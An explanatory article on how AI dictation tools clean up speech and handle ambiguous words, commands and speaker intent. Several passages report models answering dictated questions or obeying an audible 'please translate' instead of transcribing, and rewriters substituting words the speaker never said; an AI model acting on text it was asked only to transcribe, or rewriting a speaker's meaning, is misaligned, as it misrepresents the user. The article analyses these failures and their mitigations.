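# How AI assistants should handle ambiguity when they clean up dictated speech

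## How dictated speech becomes finished text

For most of its history, dictation software aimed to record the speaker's words and left the speaker to edit them. Many tools now do this editing too, which is called cleanup. A language model removes the "ums", resolves places where the speaker changed course, adds punctuation and sometimes rephrases whole sentences or paragraphs, usually before the speaker sees any text. Speech often allows more than one interpretation, but the software has to choose one, and the resulting text goes out under the speaker's name.

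Suppose someone presses a key and dictates a chat message to a colleague:

*Um, tell Laurent I'm not paying the thirty, no, twenty five dollars.*

The message they want is "Tell Laurent I'm not paying the $25." A verbatim transcript, which records every word as spoken, has twelve words; the finished message has seven. Part of the difference is disfluency, the umbrella term for fillers, repetitions, false starts and self-corrections. "Um" is a filler, a sound or word that buys the speaker time and adds nothing to the message. "Thirty, no, twenty five" is a self-correction, where new words replace ones just spoken. The "$25" comes from inverse text normalisation, which converts spoken numbers, dates and amounts into their usual written form. (Hence "inverse": speech synthesisers do the opposite and expand "$25" into words.)

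### From the microphone to the text field

The first model in the chain is the recogniser, which turns audio into words. In recent designs, such as the one in Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), an encoder converts the sound wave into a sequence of numerical representations, and a decoder then writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token has a probability that depends on the audio and on the tokens before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole transcript:

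P(transcript | audio) = P(w₁ | audio) × P(w₂ | w₁, audio) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, audio) × …

Several transcripts can score well on the same audio. Beam search, a common decoding method, retains a fixed number of the most probable partial transcripts at each step and ends with a ranked list. Each entry is a hypothesis. For the message above, the top of the list might look like this:

1. um tell lauren i'm not paying the thirty no twenty five dollars
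2. um tell laurent i'm not paying the thirty no twenty five dollars
3. um tell lauren i'm now paying the thirty no twenty five dollars

Systems differ in how much of this list they pass to the next model. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), an experiment on West Frisian, kept 50 partial transcripts during decoding and gave the five best hypotheses to a language model. In one version, the model had to pick one of the five by number. In the other, it wrote its own transcript and could use words that none of the five contained. Other systems pass on only one transcript. If that happens here, the next model has no evidence that "Laurent" came a close second.

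That next model, the rewriter, turns spoken wording into written text. The rewriter in *AgenticASR* (Jiang, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) has a typical job: it must remove fillers, smooth out repetitions, format numbers, and keep only the final version of anything the speaker corrected. It must also use spelling hints, so that "Mary, ends with ie" becomes "Marie", and return text unchanged if it already reads as writing.

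The simplest method is to run the rewriter once, when the speaker stops. Jiang and colleagues also built a version that runs during speech. It splits the transcript into segments of at most 80 characters, rewrites the latest segment together with the two before it, and replaces the matching text on the screen. "Thirty" could appear and then change to "$25" a moment later, when the speaker corrects the amount. If the correction comes after the original words have left those three segments, the rewriter can no longer change them.

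The last step is inserting the text into an app. On desktop, Wispr Flow, a dictation product for computers and phones, inserts the completed text after the user stops speaking, with no live word-by-word transcript. The speaker may therefore first see the message as "Tell Lauren I'm not paying the $25", with nothing to show that the name was in doubt. The company tells users to read the text before sending it. Garg (2025), the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *Technical Challenges Behind Flow* that users expect finished text within 700 milliseconds of when they stop speaking. Garg's targets were under 200 milliseconds for the recogniser, under 200 for the language model and at most 200 for the network.

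### One model or two

Wispr Flow has a separate recogniser and rewriter. Garg told the software engineering podcast SE Radio (2026) that each dictation goes through both a speech model and a language model. This design lets a developer replace either model without replacing the other. Jiang and colleagues, for example, paired the same rewriter with two different recognisers. In *FormalASR*, Ning, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that the second model adds processing time and uses more memory, and that errors from the first stage carry over into the second.

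Their alternative is a single speech model that turns Chinese audio into formal written Chinese, with no transcript in between. Alibaba's models can do this too. They recognize and polish speech in the same decoding pass, and a yes-or-no instruction selects verbatim or polished text. Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* also describes a model that converts raw audio directly into polished, formatted text.

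The two designs differ most when a word is doubtful. A rewriter that receives only the top hypothesis has the word "lauren", the sentence around it and whatever it learned about language in training. It can check whether a word fits the sentence, but not whether it matches the sound. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical dictation. The transcript correctly read "loss of hair". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only the text, changed it to "loss of hearing", which is also a normal phrase. When the same model was given the recording as well, it left the transcript unchanged.

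Adding audio doesn't always improve the result. In another of their examples, the transcript had "forxa" for the drug Forxiga. The text-only run corrected the name, presumably from general knowledge of drug names, while the run with audio kept "forxa". These are single illustrative cases, and the instructions differed between the two runs, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Some ambiguities remain even with perfect access to the audio. Garg (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges and Promising Directions in Speech Recognition Research*, says "Hey Lauren" and "Hey Laurent" are virtually indistinguishable in a short recording, and repeats a doctor's example in which "gabapentin 900 3 times a day" became "gabapentin 903 times a day". The recipient's email address might resolve the first ambiguity, and medical knowledge resolves the second. Both designs can use such context. Wispr's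 approach, as Garg describes it, draws on the current app, the user's history, familiar names and a numerical profile of the user's voice. Alibaba's models accept earlier turns of a conversation and lists of likely terms, but Alibaba trained them to treat the current audio as the main evidence.

Other systems are hybrids. The survey *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025) covers separate correctors that receive acoustic information along with the ranked hypotheses, and one that receives the speaker's lip movements.

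The recording only partly guides how a single model polishes speech. The model has the audio when it runs, but it learned what polished text looks like from examples rewritten without audio. Ning and colleagues made their examples by having a text-only language model rewrite existing transcripts. Alibaba did much the same for its real recordings, then filtered out rewrites that had lost meaning or gained unsupported words.

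A single model also doesn't have to produce an intermediate transcript. Google's developer documentation for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lists two modes, `verbatim` (the default) and `smart`, and smart mode can't supply word timestamps or speaker labels. A developer who wants to trace a polished word back to its place in the recording therefore has to request a verbatim version too. They might want to do this because the model can add details the speaker didn't say. In one of Google's examples, a speaker proposes Tuesday for a meeting, then switches to "Wednesday at two", and the polished sentence gives the time as "2:00 PM". The model added "PM", which is almost certainly right for a meeting.

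### Counting errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is word error rate, or WER. An evaluator lines up the output with a reference transcript, normally one made by a person, and counts three things: substitutions (S), where one word stands in for another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where there is an extra one. With N words in the reference, the formula, as it appears in *Beyond WER* (2026), is

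WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

With the twelve spoken words as the reference, suppose the recogniser produces "um tell lauren i'm not paying thirty no twenty five dollars". It has made one substitution, "Lauren" for "Laurent", and one deletion, the missing "the", so WER is 100 × (1 + 1 + 0) / 12, or 16.7%. If it keeps "the" but drops "not", it produces "um tell lauren i'm paying the thirty no twenty five dollars". WER is still 16.7%, although the first transcript is only slightly clumsy and the second commits the speaker to paying.

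Word error rate (WER) is even more misleading for cleaned-up text. The message the speaker wanted, "Tell Laurent I'm not paying the $25", has a WER of 50% against the same verbatim reference, with six errors for twelve words. Leaving out "um" counts as a deletion, and writing "$25" for "thirty no twenty five dollars" counts as one substitution and four deletions. Jiang and colleagues make the general complaint that WER can't tell a valid formatting choice from an error of meaning.

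One way around this is to compare cleaned output with a cleaned reference. Ning and colleagues did this using character error rate (the same calculation over characters), and their larger model cut the rate from 23.9% to 15.0% on one test set. But a language model had written the references, and the baseline was a recogniser built to keep every word, so it was bound to score badly. The result shows that the new model learned the style of those references, but not whether it kept the speaker's meaning, which researchers measure separately.

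WER's disregard for meaning matters most when one small word can reverse what a patient reported. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". For that study, two clinicians read 298 pairs of patient utterances, each a true transcript and a recogniser's version, and judged whether the errors would change their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked their judgements poorly. So did newer metrics that compare sentences by meaning, because they score two sentences that differ only in a "not" as very similar. The clinicians agreed on 79% of cases before discussion, and most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. *Beyond WER* measures negation errors separately, as the share of dialogues in which a finding such as "no fever" becomes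 "fever" or the reverse.

WER is still useful for comparing recognisers, but a buyer can learn only a limited amount from a headline figure. Google reports 2.6% for Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on recorded audio, as measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. That is about one error per 38 words, but a buyer can't tell from it which words are wrong. Averages also hide how error rates vary with the length of the dictation. In tests for Wispr Flow's *Canto* (2026), the company's latest recogniser, dictations of one or two words had the highest error rates across the models compared. A single error in a two-word dictation is a 50% error rate, and such a short dictation provides little context for working out a doubtful word.

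### Cleanup in current products

By late 2026 automatic cleanup had moved from specialist apps into the phone keyboard. Google announced Rambler, a dictation mode for its Gboard keyboard on Android, in May. *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* (Brooks, 2026) promises that Rambler will take "the important parts" of what someone says and fit them into a concise message. That goes well beyond removing "um", because it requires judging which parts are important. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe now powers Rambler and dictation in the Gemini app for Mac, and Google says Chrome will follow.

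Li (2026) found in *Pixel 11's Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time* that no text appears until the user taps a checkmark. According to Droid Life, users can undo edits or open the full original transcript.

Wispr Flow cleans up dictated text by default. *How do I use Smart Formatting & Backtrack*, a Wispr Flow help page from November 2026, explains how to turn this off on computers and iPhones; Android has no such setting. The page also warns that formatting does not correct misheard words, so a misheard "Lauren" would remain in the text. The desktop app keeps the original dictation and can restore it. By Garg's count, users were already dictating a billion words a month with the product in September 2025.

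Smaller products work similarly. OpenWhispr's *Dictation cleanup* states plainly that the pasted text "usually isn't the raw transcript", and cleanup is on by default. Raycast, a launcher app with its own dictation, can restyle text to suit an email or a chat. Its *Dictation* manual notes that some baseline cleanup continues even when restyling is off.

Samsung may add a similar feature to its keyboard. *Samsung Keyboard could soon get its own version of Gboard's Rambler mode* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report of a "Refine Voice Input" option in an internal test build. Samsung has not announced the option.

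Tools that only transcribe are still common. They may add punctuation, but they don't change the speaker's words. Gboard keeps its older voice typing under the name "Standard", and Alibaba offers no polishing in its live-streaming and audio-file versions. Levytam (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Adds Live Dictation and Drops 10-Minute Recording Limit* that ChatGPT now transcribes prompts as the user speaks, and does not mention rewriting.

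Often, though, the same product can give the same person edited prose at one time and a transcript with the "ums" left in at another. Rambler polishes text in the cloud, and Android Authority confirmed with Google that it switches to ordinary offline voice typing once a user reaches a usage limit, as it does without a good connection. Wispr Flow on desktop pastes unformatted text into AI apps and coding terminals. If OpenWhispr's cleanup fails, the app pastes the raw transcript with a short notice.

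## What can be ambiguous in dictated words

Dictation can go wrong through noise, ambiguity or vagueness, which people often confuse. Noise makes words inaudible, as when a lorry passes or the speaker turns away from the microphone. Ambiguous words are audible but can be read in more than one way. Speech is vague when the speaker hasn't yet decided what they mean. A rewriter can turn any of these into a smooth sentence, so the finished text may not show that there was a problem.

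Suppose someone dictates a furniture order. If a lorry drowned out the number in "we need … chairs", the tool has no readings to choose between, so it should leave a gap or ask the speaker to repeat the number. If the number could have been either "fifteen" or "fifty", the tool can offer both and let the speaker choose. If the speaker said "we need a few more chairs", the tool should keep those words. Asking "how many?" would demand a decision the speaker hasn't made, and writing "three" would make that decision for them.

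Speech models sometimes produce words when there is no intelligible speech. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 520 clips of background noise, silence, music and speech too faint to make out. The correct output was no text. Every model produced text for some of the clips, from 5.4% of them for StepAudio-R1 to 16.0% for FireRed. FunASR-Nano did so for only 6.9%, but its invented text averaged 54 characters, at least three times the length of any other model's. A speaker would probably notice a sentence added during silence, but a plausible number added in the middle of a real sentence is harder to spot, and this test doesn't cover that case.

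Partial noise can also create ambiguity. A cough over the end of "can't" leaves enough sound to rule out most words, but not "can".

### Words that sound alike

"The council voted to raise the old theatre" sounds identical to "The council voted to raze the old theatre", but "raze" means "demolish". More often, the words only sound similar. In quick American speech, the "t" in "can't" may be barely audible, so "I can't make it on Friday" can be transcribed as "I can make it on Friday". "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in their endings, so an order for 15 chairs can become an order for 50.

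The surrounding words often settle the matter. Someone who adds "so go without me" almost certainly said "can't". In the usual probabilistic treatment, the software combines two kinds of evidence:

P(word | sound, context) ∝ P(sound | word) × P(word | context)

The formula assumes that context affects which word the speaker chooses, but not how that word sounds. Suppose the sound favours "Laurent" over "Lauren" by 4 to 1, but this speaker writes to a Lauren nine times as often as to a Laurent. The combined odds are 9 to 4 for "Lauren", a probability of about 69%. "Lauren" is more likely to be right, but choosing it will be wrong every time the speaker meant Laurent. Because context favours the usual message, relying on it causes errors mostly in unusual ones.

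Wang and colleagues measured the effect with GSR-PACE, a Chinese test set (PACE stands for "Phonetic Ambiguity with Contextual Evidence"). Their pipeline first generated a realistic scenario, with a user profile and a set of names and terms. It then wrote an utterance and its context, and added sound-alikes around the important names. A final filter kept an item only if the competing words sounded similar, differed in meaning, and could be told apart using the context. The models had to transcribe literally, so they could use context to choose between words but not to rephrase.

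The table gives character error rates in percent for three models, with each kind of context supplied separately.

| Model | No context | List of likely terms | Subject area | Long context | Dialogue history | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunASR | 6.35 | 4.30 | 6.20 | 5.87 | 3.76 | 6.18 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.73 | 7.97 | 8.86 | 6.26 | 6.31 | 8.85 |
| UniGSR | 8.52 | 4.79 | 9.65 | 5.73 | 6.01 | 17.00 |

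Dialogue history cut FunASR's error rate from 6.35% to 3.76%. Earlier turns narrow down which people and things the speaker is likely to mention next. But a user profile raised the error rate of UniGSR, the researchers' own model, from 8.52% to 17.00%. Wang and colleagues suggest that overly specific context can conflict with the audio. That can't be the whole explanation, because user profiles hardly changed the other two models' error rates, so how a model uses context seems to matter as much as what the context contains.

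These results probably overstate how much context helps. The filter removed every item that context couldn't resolve, whereas in ordinary dictation the previous message may be about something else. The error rate also covers every character in the utterance, so it doesn't show how often a model got the ambiguous name right.

### Punctuation, stress and reference

Speakers rarely pronounce their punctuation. "No changes are needed" approves a draft, and "No, changes are needed" sends it back. "I'll call the client tomorrow you send the draft" could become either of these:

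- I'll call the client tomorrow. You send the draft.
- I'll call the client. Tomorrow you send the draft.

It can also be unclear where the parts of a spoken number divide, so "It costs two fifty" may mean $2.50 or $250. A missing comma can matter in court, as when a Louisiana judge found a suspect's reference to a "lawyer dog" too ambiguous to count as a request for a lawyer.

Pauses help show where sentences end, but people also pause to think. *Toward Interactive Dictation* (Li, Eisner and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which someone said "Change elude mansion to elude mentioned", and Microsoft's recogniser put a full stop after "Change". In another recording, it ran two sentences together.

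Intonation can distinguish a statement from a question, as in "You've paid them." and "You've paid them?" Stress can change what a sentence implies. "I didn't ask Sam to cancel" suggests that the speaker asked someone else if the stress is on "Sam", or asked Sam to do something different if it is on "cancel". A verbatim transcript leaves both readings open. A rewriter that turns the sentence into "I asked someone else to cancel" has picked one, and if it received only text, it had no evidence for the choice.

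A model with access to the recording could do better, though many currently don't. In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) tested audio language models on questions such as which word a speaker stressed or which of two segments had the higher pitch. Nineteen open models averaged 33.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.4%. They then replaced each recording with a synthetic voice reading the same words, which removed the original intonation. Gemini's score fell by 26.4 percentage points and the open models' by only 3.1, so the open models had been getting little from the speaker's delivery.

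The information was still often present inside the model. When Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Google's Gemma-4 12B, it correctly identified which of two utterances was higher in pitch 97.9% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. Additional training raised another model's score on the stress and pitch tasks from 34.0% to 78.4%, with almost no change on questions about the words; that model was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. These results suggest that a rewriter given the audio may still not use the tone of voice, but they come from quiz questions about recordings and don't show how often a dictation tool misses a stressed word.

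Pronouns can be ambiguous too. In "Chris told Dan he was late", the late person could be either man:

- Chris told Dan that Dan was late.
- Chris told Dan that Chris was late.

When a dictated message mentions two men and then says "he", the speaker knows which man is meant, and the recipient may too. If the tool keeps "he", the recipient can use what they know about the two men to interpret it, as they would in conversation. If the tool shortens or clarifies the sentence, it may change the meaning. "Send me the report on Tuesday" is similarly ambiguous. Rewriting it as "On Tuesday, send me the report" sets a deadline, while "Send me Tuesday's report" identifies a document.

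### Words for the page and words for the tool

People also say things to a dictation tool that they don't want written down. They name punctuation marks, spell names, ask for deletions and talk to someone else in the room. These words are mixed in with the message, and the wording often doesn't distinguish them from it.

Punctuation names are the simplest case. If a tool treats "period" as a mark, "The trial period ends on Friday" becomes "The trial. Ends on Friday." MacMost's *20 Voice Control Dictation Tips* warns that such words are hard to dictate with Apple's Voice Control and suggests saying the word twice, which works only some of the time. Wispr Flow uses context, keeping the word when the speaker is clearly discussing a mark, as in "remove the comma", and favouring the symbol when the use is ambiguous.

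Spelling hints are harder, because the tool has to act on them and then leave them out of the text. Jiang and colleagues' test set of 917 recordings included a small sample of 47 with spoken spellings or explanations. On these, their specially trained rewriter scored 75.2 out of 100, while a general-purpose language model working from the same recogniser scored 37.1. The gap was much smaller on dictated memos, where the scores were 81.2 and 70.1.

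"Delete that" can be a command or part of a message, as in "If Sam sends the old version, delete that." Microsoft's *Dictation with Dragon Copilot quick start guide*, written for medical dictation, lists "delete that" as a spoken command. "Stop listening" ends Microsoft's voice typing in Windows, but a teacher might dictate "Pupils stop listening after lunch." Dictation software can also type out words that were meant as a command. In the forum thread *Anyone using 'undo' features of Apple Dictation?*, someone with an injured wrist reports that Apple's ordinary dictation typed "delete last word" as text. A reply recommends Voice Control, a separate Apple feature that supports spoken editing.

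When a tool types a command as text, the speaker can see the stray words and remove them. But if it mistakes text for a command, it may delete something or press a key, and the words that caused this disappear from the page.

Sometimes a correction contains no command. *VoiceAlign* (2026) describes "one-step re-dictation", in which the user says only the right phrase and an algorithm works out which part of the text it should replace. Someone who sees "Tell Lauren I'm not paying the $25" could just say "Laurent". The software must then determine whether this replaces "Lauren" or is the next word of the message. Self-corrections within a sentence pose a similar problem.

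A more conspicuous failure is answering a dictated question instead of transcribing it. For example, a user dictates "what time is the meeting tomorrow" to send to a colleague, and the tool types an answer. OpenWhispr has a help page for this complaint. In *Ability to have language model ignore questions*, a Superwhisper user describes dictating search queries and getting answers, even after adding an instruction not to answer questions. *Transcribe, Don’t Answer*, a post about the Blabby browser extension, describes the same behaviour. These individual complaints show that the failure recurs across products, but not how common it is.

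A language model that cleans up dictation can mistake a dictated question for one addressed to it, because it usually receives both the developer's instructions and the user's dictation as text and has been trained to respond helpfully to requests. Speech models that work directly from audio have a similar weakness. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which recognisers obeyed an audible "please translate" instead of transcribing it, and proposes a decoding method to reduce such failures. The recordings were chosen because each model had already failed on them, so the collection is a stress test and does not show how often these failures occur.

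OpenWhispr's stated policy is that cleanup does not answer questions or follow dictated instructions. This is a sensible default for requests that would produce new content. If the tool writes out a dictated question, a speaker who meant to send it has the text they wanted, and one who wanted an answer can see the question on the screen and ask it elsewhere. But the policy can't cover every instruction, because users expect "new paragraph" to start a new paragraph. A workable rule is that the tool should follow instructions about how to set down the current text and write out requests for anything else.

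Remarks to other people fit neither category. *Pisets* (2026), a paper on a speech recognition system for lectures and interviews, describes a Russian dictation exercise in which the reader added comments that weren't part of the text. Automatic filtering didn't remove enough of the comments, so the researchers had to use a second reading without them to get a clean text.

### Interactive dictation in 2023

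Li and colleagues tried to let people mix dictation and commands freely in one stream of speech. Commercial systems at the time required fixed trigger words. The researchers wanted a tool that worked more like a human assistant, who can usually tell words meant for a letter from remarks about the letter. They also had accessibility in mind, citing a 2013 study by Azenkot and Lee in which people with visual impairments spent 80% of their time editing text and 20% dictating it.

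No suitable data existed, so researchers built a dataset called TERTiUS. Eleven people dictated emails and corrected them by voice, phrasing their commands however they liked. They held down a key while speaking a command, which labelled each stretch of speech as dictation or command. Afterwards they edited the document by hand to show what each command should have done. The dataset has 1,320 sessions, containing 959 stretches of dictation and 3,225 commands. The speakers began their correction commands with at least 22 different words, whereas Dragon, the best-known commercial product, accepted only one.

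The system first divided the transcript into dictation and commands, then repaired recognition errors in the commands and carried them out. It divided 85.3% of the test transcripts exactly right, and its F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious segments, was 90.9%. It was less accurate at carrying out the commands, producing the correct document 28% of the time with T5, a small model that took 1.3 seconds per command. With GPT-3, it was correct 55% of the time but took 7 seconds, ten times the limit that Wispr Flow later set for producing finished text. These command scores apply only when the system has already found each command correctly, so a complete system would have done worse.

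The model used context to correct some misheard commands. One speaker appeared to say "Delete the period after events", but the email didn't contain the word "events". It ended with the name "Vince", so the model changed "events" to "Vince" in the command. The system mistook other commands for dictation. After dictating "You learned", one speaker said "You lie not you learned" to replace it with "You lie", but the system typed all of those words into the text.

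Language models have improved so much since 2023 that the 28% and 55% figures are mainly of historical interest. The disguised commands are a more lasting problem, because the words alone allow both readings. Li and colleagues point out that people dictating to another person often mark a command by changing their pitch, loudness or timing. Their system worked only from text, so it lacked these cues.

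### How current tools separate the two

Several products now ask the user to signal a command so that the software doesn't have to guess. Wispr Flow's *How to use Command Mode* explains that on a computer the user holds a shortcut, speaks an instruction and releases the keys. Saying "Hey Flow" during ordinary dictation doesn't start a command, and the mode is off by default. The TERTiUS speakers labelled their recordings in almost exactly this way, but the researchers hoped a model would learn to infer the labels. The shortcut works well for people with a free hand, but it is less help to people who dictate because they can't easily use a keyboard, and spoken editing matters most to them.

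Saying an assistant's name lets a user give it instructions hands-free, but the name can also be part of the dictated text. OpenWhispr treats a dictation as an instruction if it begins with the name of the user's voice agent. The software looks for the name in the transcript before prompting a language model, so an ordinary name can trigger it by accident. The company advises choosing a name the user would never say by chance. In *Diane, I wrote a lecture by talking about it*, the programmer Simon Willison describes how Matt Webb dictates notes while running and has Claude clean up the transcript as "Diane", a secretary who also follows any instructions addressed to her. Webb can say "Diane", ask for a point to move to an earlier section and carry on talking. Claude, rather than a search for the name, determines which words are addressed to Diane. The name comes from *Twin Peaks*, so Claude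 might treat a mention of Diane in a lecture about that programme as an instruction.

Other tools reserve particular phrases as commands. According to Apple's *Use Voice Control commands to interact with your Mac*, Voice Control's Dictation mode types anything that isn't a command, and users can switch to a Command mode that types nothing. *StepWrite* (2025), a system for composing text by voice, uses two-word commands such as "skip question" because a single word like "skip" comes up too easily in normal speech. None of its commands went off by mistake during the researchers' experiment.

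In *YAZSES*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) reports a similar result for an offline dictation program with a fixed command grammar. The program chose the right action for all 68 test phrases and mistook none of 80 lines of ordinary prose for a command. With only 80 lines tested, the true rate of such mistakes could still be nearly 4%. The test also used correct written text, so it didn't cover cases where a recogniser mishears an ordinary phrase as a command.

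A phrase's position can further narrow its possible meanings. A forum post, *WisprFlow tip*, relays the company's explanation of its "press enter" command. Once a user turns the feature on, saying "press enter" at the end of a dictation makes Wispr Flow paste the text without those two words and press the key, which normally sends the message in a chat app. But someone dictating login instructions to a colleague might also end with "type the code and press enter" and want the words kept.

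## What a cleaned-up text should be faithful to

A cleaned-up text can be faithful to a speaker in several ways, and they sometimes conflict. Suppose Priya asks a colleague, "Could you cover my shift on Thursday?" The colleague dictates a reply:

*Um, yeah, I, I guess I could probably do Tuesday.*

The recording is clear and the recogniser gets every word right. The tool could still produce any of these texts:

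| What the text is faithful to | Text |
|---|---|
| The words | Um, yeah, I, I guess I could probably do Tuesday. |
| The content asserted | I could probably do Tuesday. |
| The speaker's final intention | I could probably do Thursday. |
| The speaker's stance and voice | Yeah, I guess I could probably do Tuesday. |

A text that is faithful to the words is a verbatim transcript. The content asserted is what the speaker has told Priya, however they phrased it. It includes "probably", because without that word the speaker would be promising more than they did. The final intention is the message the speaker wanted to send; in the table, we assume they meant to accept and said the wrong day. Stance is the speaker's attitude to what they are saying, and here "I guess" suggests some reluctance. Voice is their characteristic way of saying it, such as the casual "yeah".

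One text can satisfy several of these aims. "Yeah, I guess I could probably do Thursday" would suit both the intention and the voice. But the text can name only one day, so a developer must decide which aim takes priority when they conflict.

Researchers often use "final intention" in a narrower sense. Jiang and colleagues want their rewriter to produce the speaker's "final intended message", and Alibaba trains its models to preserve the speaker's "final intent". Both sets of rules mainly cover corrections the speaker makes aloud. When someone says "thirty, no, twenty five", the final version is in the recording. The reply to Priya contains no correction, so a rewriter that followed these rules would presumably keep "Tuesday". To write "Thursday", it would have to infer an intention the speaker never voiced.

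Stance and voice are easy to lose because they often depend on words that look dispensable. *TalkLess* (Benharrak, Peng and Pavel, 2025) describes software that shortens recordings such as podcasts and lectures by editing the transcript and then changing the audio to match. It treats preserving the speaker's style as a separate goal from preserving the important information. Style here includes pitch and pace, but also word choice, such as a favourite adjective or a regional "somethin'". Dictated text has no pitch or pace, so its style has to come from the wording.

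The TalkLess interface also sorts edits by how likely they are to change the meaning. From least to most risky, these are removing fillers, removing repetitions, removing emphasis, clarifying, and removing information. A dictation tool could use a similar ranking to make low-risk edits freely and be more cautious with the rest. In a trial, three creators edited their own recordings and compared the results with fully synthesised versions. They worried that full synthesis would lose their vocal authenticity, and preferred TalkLess, which reuses the original speech where it can. This is weak evidence about dictation, because only three people took part and they were judging the sound of their own voices.

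### How much a tool may change

Wang and colleagues divide speech-to-text output into four levels by how far the tool may depart from the spoken words. The examples below apply their levels to the message about Laurent.

| Level | What the tool may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: literal transcription | Record the words, including hesitations and repetitions | um tell laurent i'm not paying the thirty no twenty five dollars |
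| 1: canonical reformulation | Make surface changes, such as adding punctuation and capitals or writing numbers as figures | Um, tell Laurent I'm not paying the $30, no, $25. |
| 2: semantic reformulation | Remove disfluencies, paraphrase or translate, while preserving the meaning | Tell Laurent I'm not paying the $25. |
| 3: speech-grounded structuring | Summarise the speech or extract information from it | Recipient: Laurent. Payment: refused. Amount: $25. |

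At level 1, the tool must not change any of the following:

- names and other entities
- numerical values
- expressions of time
- negations
- logical relations, such as the difference between "if Laurent asks" and "because Laurent asked"

Even this modest level requires interpretation, because a surface change such as the comma in "No, changes are needed" can reverse a message.

The list does not include hedges such as "probably". A level 1 tool would keep them anyway, because it keeps the words. A level 2 tool may paraphrase, so whether it must keep hedges depends on whether they count as part of the meaning. Wang and colleagues say that a level 3 summary should preserve uncertainty, which suggests that they would count them. At levels 2 and 3, a text could lose every trace of the speaker's style and still qualify.

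The level 2 requirement also leaves open what "meaning" covers. Wang and colleagues write it as

Sem(f(T)) = Sem(T)

where T is the literal transcript, f(T) is the rewritten version and Sem stands for semantic content. Read strictly, this would forbid the tool from deleting "thirty, no", since anyone reading the transcript learns that the speaker first said thirty. Yet they explicitly allow level 2 tools to resolve self-corrections. The equation therefore works only if "semantic content" already means the speaker's final message. A developer has to make that choice before applying the equation.

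A separate condition, called grounding, is meant to keep invented content out at every level:

R(S) = {Y | G(Y, S) ≥ γ}

Here S is the speech, Y is a candidate text, and G is a score for how well the speech supports the text. R(S) is the set of all texts that score at least γ (gamma). Wang and colleagues describe any text that scores lower as a hallucination. The definition doesn't specify how to calculate G or what value γ should have, so it states a goal that developers can't yet test for.

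Grounding can rule out unsupported text, but it can't resolve an ambiguity. If a recording could be either "fifteen chairs" or "fifty chairs", both texts may count as grounded. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, the model then produces whichever permitted text is most probable given the speech, the instructions and the context, whether its probability is 95% or 51%. The formula includes no way to flag the uncertainty.

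Wang and colleagues also don't accept that context justifies a larger rewrite. If the speaker clearly said "Tuesday", Priya's question is no reason for the tool to write "Thursday".

The formal version of the hierarchy contains an apparent mistake. In their prose, Wang and colleagues say that higher levels allow more flexible rewriting, so the set of permitted texts should grow from level 0 to level 3. In their formula it shrinks:

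R₃(S) ⊂ R₂(S) ⊂ R₁(S) ⊂ R₀(S)

The symbol ⊂ means "is contained in", so the formula implies that every acceptable level 3 summary is also an acceptable literal transcript. This contradicts the paper's definition of level 0 as text that closely matches the spoken words.

The reversal comes from a second score, H, for how comprehensible a text is. H is a weighted average of faithfulness, coverage, preservation of key information, conciseness and readability, and each level has its own minimum. If the minimum rises with the level, fewer texts qualify at higher levels. The formula then equates a stricter demand for readable text with greater freedom to rewrite. And because H is an average, a text can make up for lower faithfulness by being concise and readable, provided it still meets the grounding condition. The prose definitions are a better guide than the formula to what a tool may do.

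### The intended message or the spoken words

The levels describe how far a tool can go, but a developer still has to decide how far it should go. Much of the cleanup in current products belongs to level 2. The argument for it, which draws on the reasons that Jiang and colleagues give, runs roughly as follows:

1. People dictate messages for others to read, and readers expect writing.
2. A verbatim transcript takes more effort to read and can obscure what the speaker finally decided. Software that acts on the transcript may also pick up an abandoned version, such as the $30.
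3. A tool can usually work out the intended message from the words and their context.
4. The tool should therefore write the intended message.

The first two premises are convincing for everyday messages. The third is weaker because the tool has to infer what the speaker meant when the speech is ambiguous, so the instruction "write what the speaker meant" doesn't tell it what to write. When the speech is clear, that instruction usually gives the same text as "write what the speaker asserted".

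In the reply to Priya, the speaker may have meant to accept and said the wrong day, or they may have been offering to work Tuesday because they can't do Thursday. "Yeah" suggests acceptance, though people also say it before proposing something else. If the tool writes "Thursday" and the speaker was offering a swap, the reply accepts a shift they may be unable to work. If it keeps "Tuesday" and the speaker misspoke, Priya receives a slightly odd reply and can ask about it.

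Jiang and colleagues require a tool to change only what the evidence supports. A defender of the argument could appeal to this sensible restriction, but it makes the tool faithful to the best-supported reading of the speaker's words rather than to the speaker's intention. It is also hard to know how well tools do when the intention is unclear. For their test set, AASR-Bench, Jiang and colleagues matched each spoken version to a clean sentence and checked that the match was unambiguous.

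The opposite view is that the tool should keep the speaker's words:

1. Anyone with the recording can check the words, but only the speaker can confirm the intention.
2. The text goes out in the speaker's name, so the speaker should choose the wording.
3. A speaker can easily delete an unwanted "um", but may not notice that a tool has replaced one plausible word with another.
4. The tool should therefore keep the words unless the speaker asks for a change.

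The first premise matters most for quotations and official records, which have their own rules. The third premise is a claim about how people read, so it needs evidence from people checking their own dictation.

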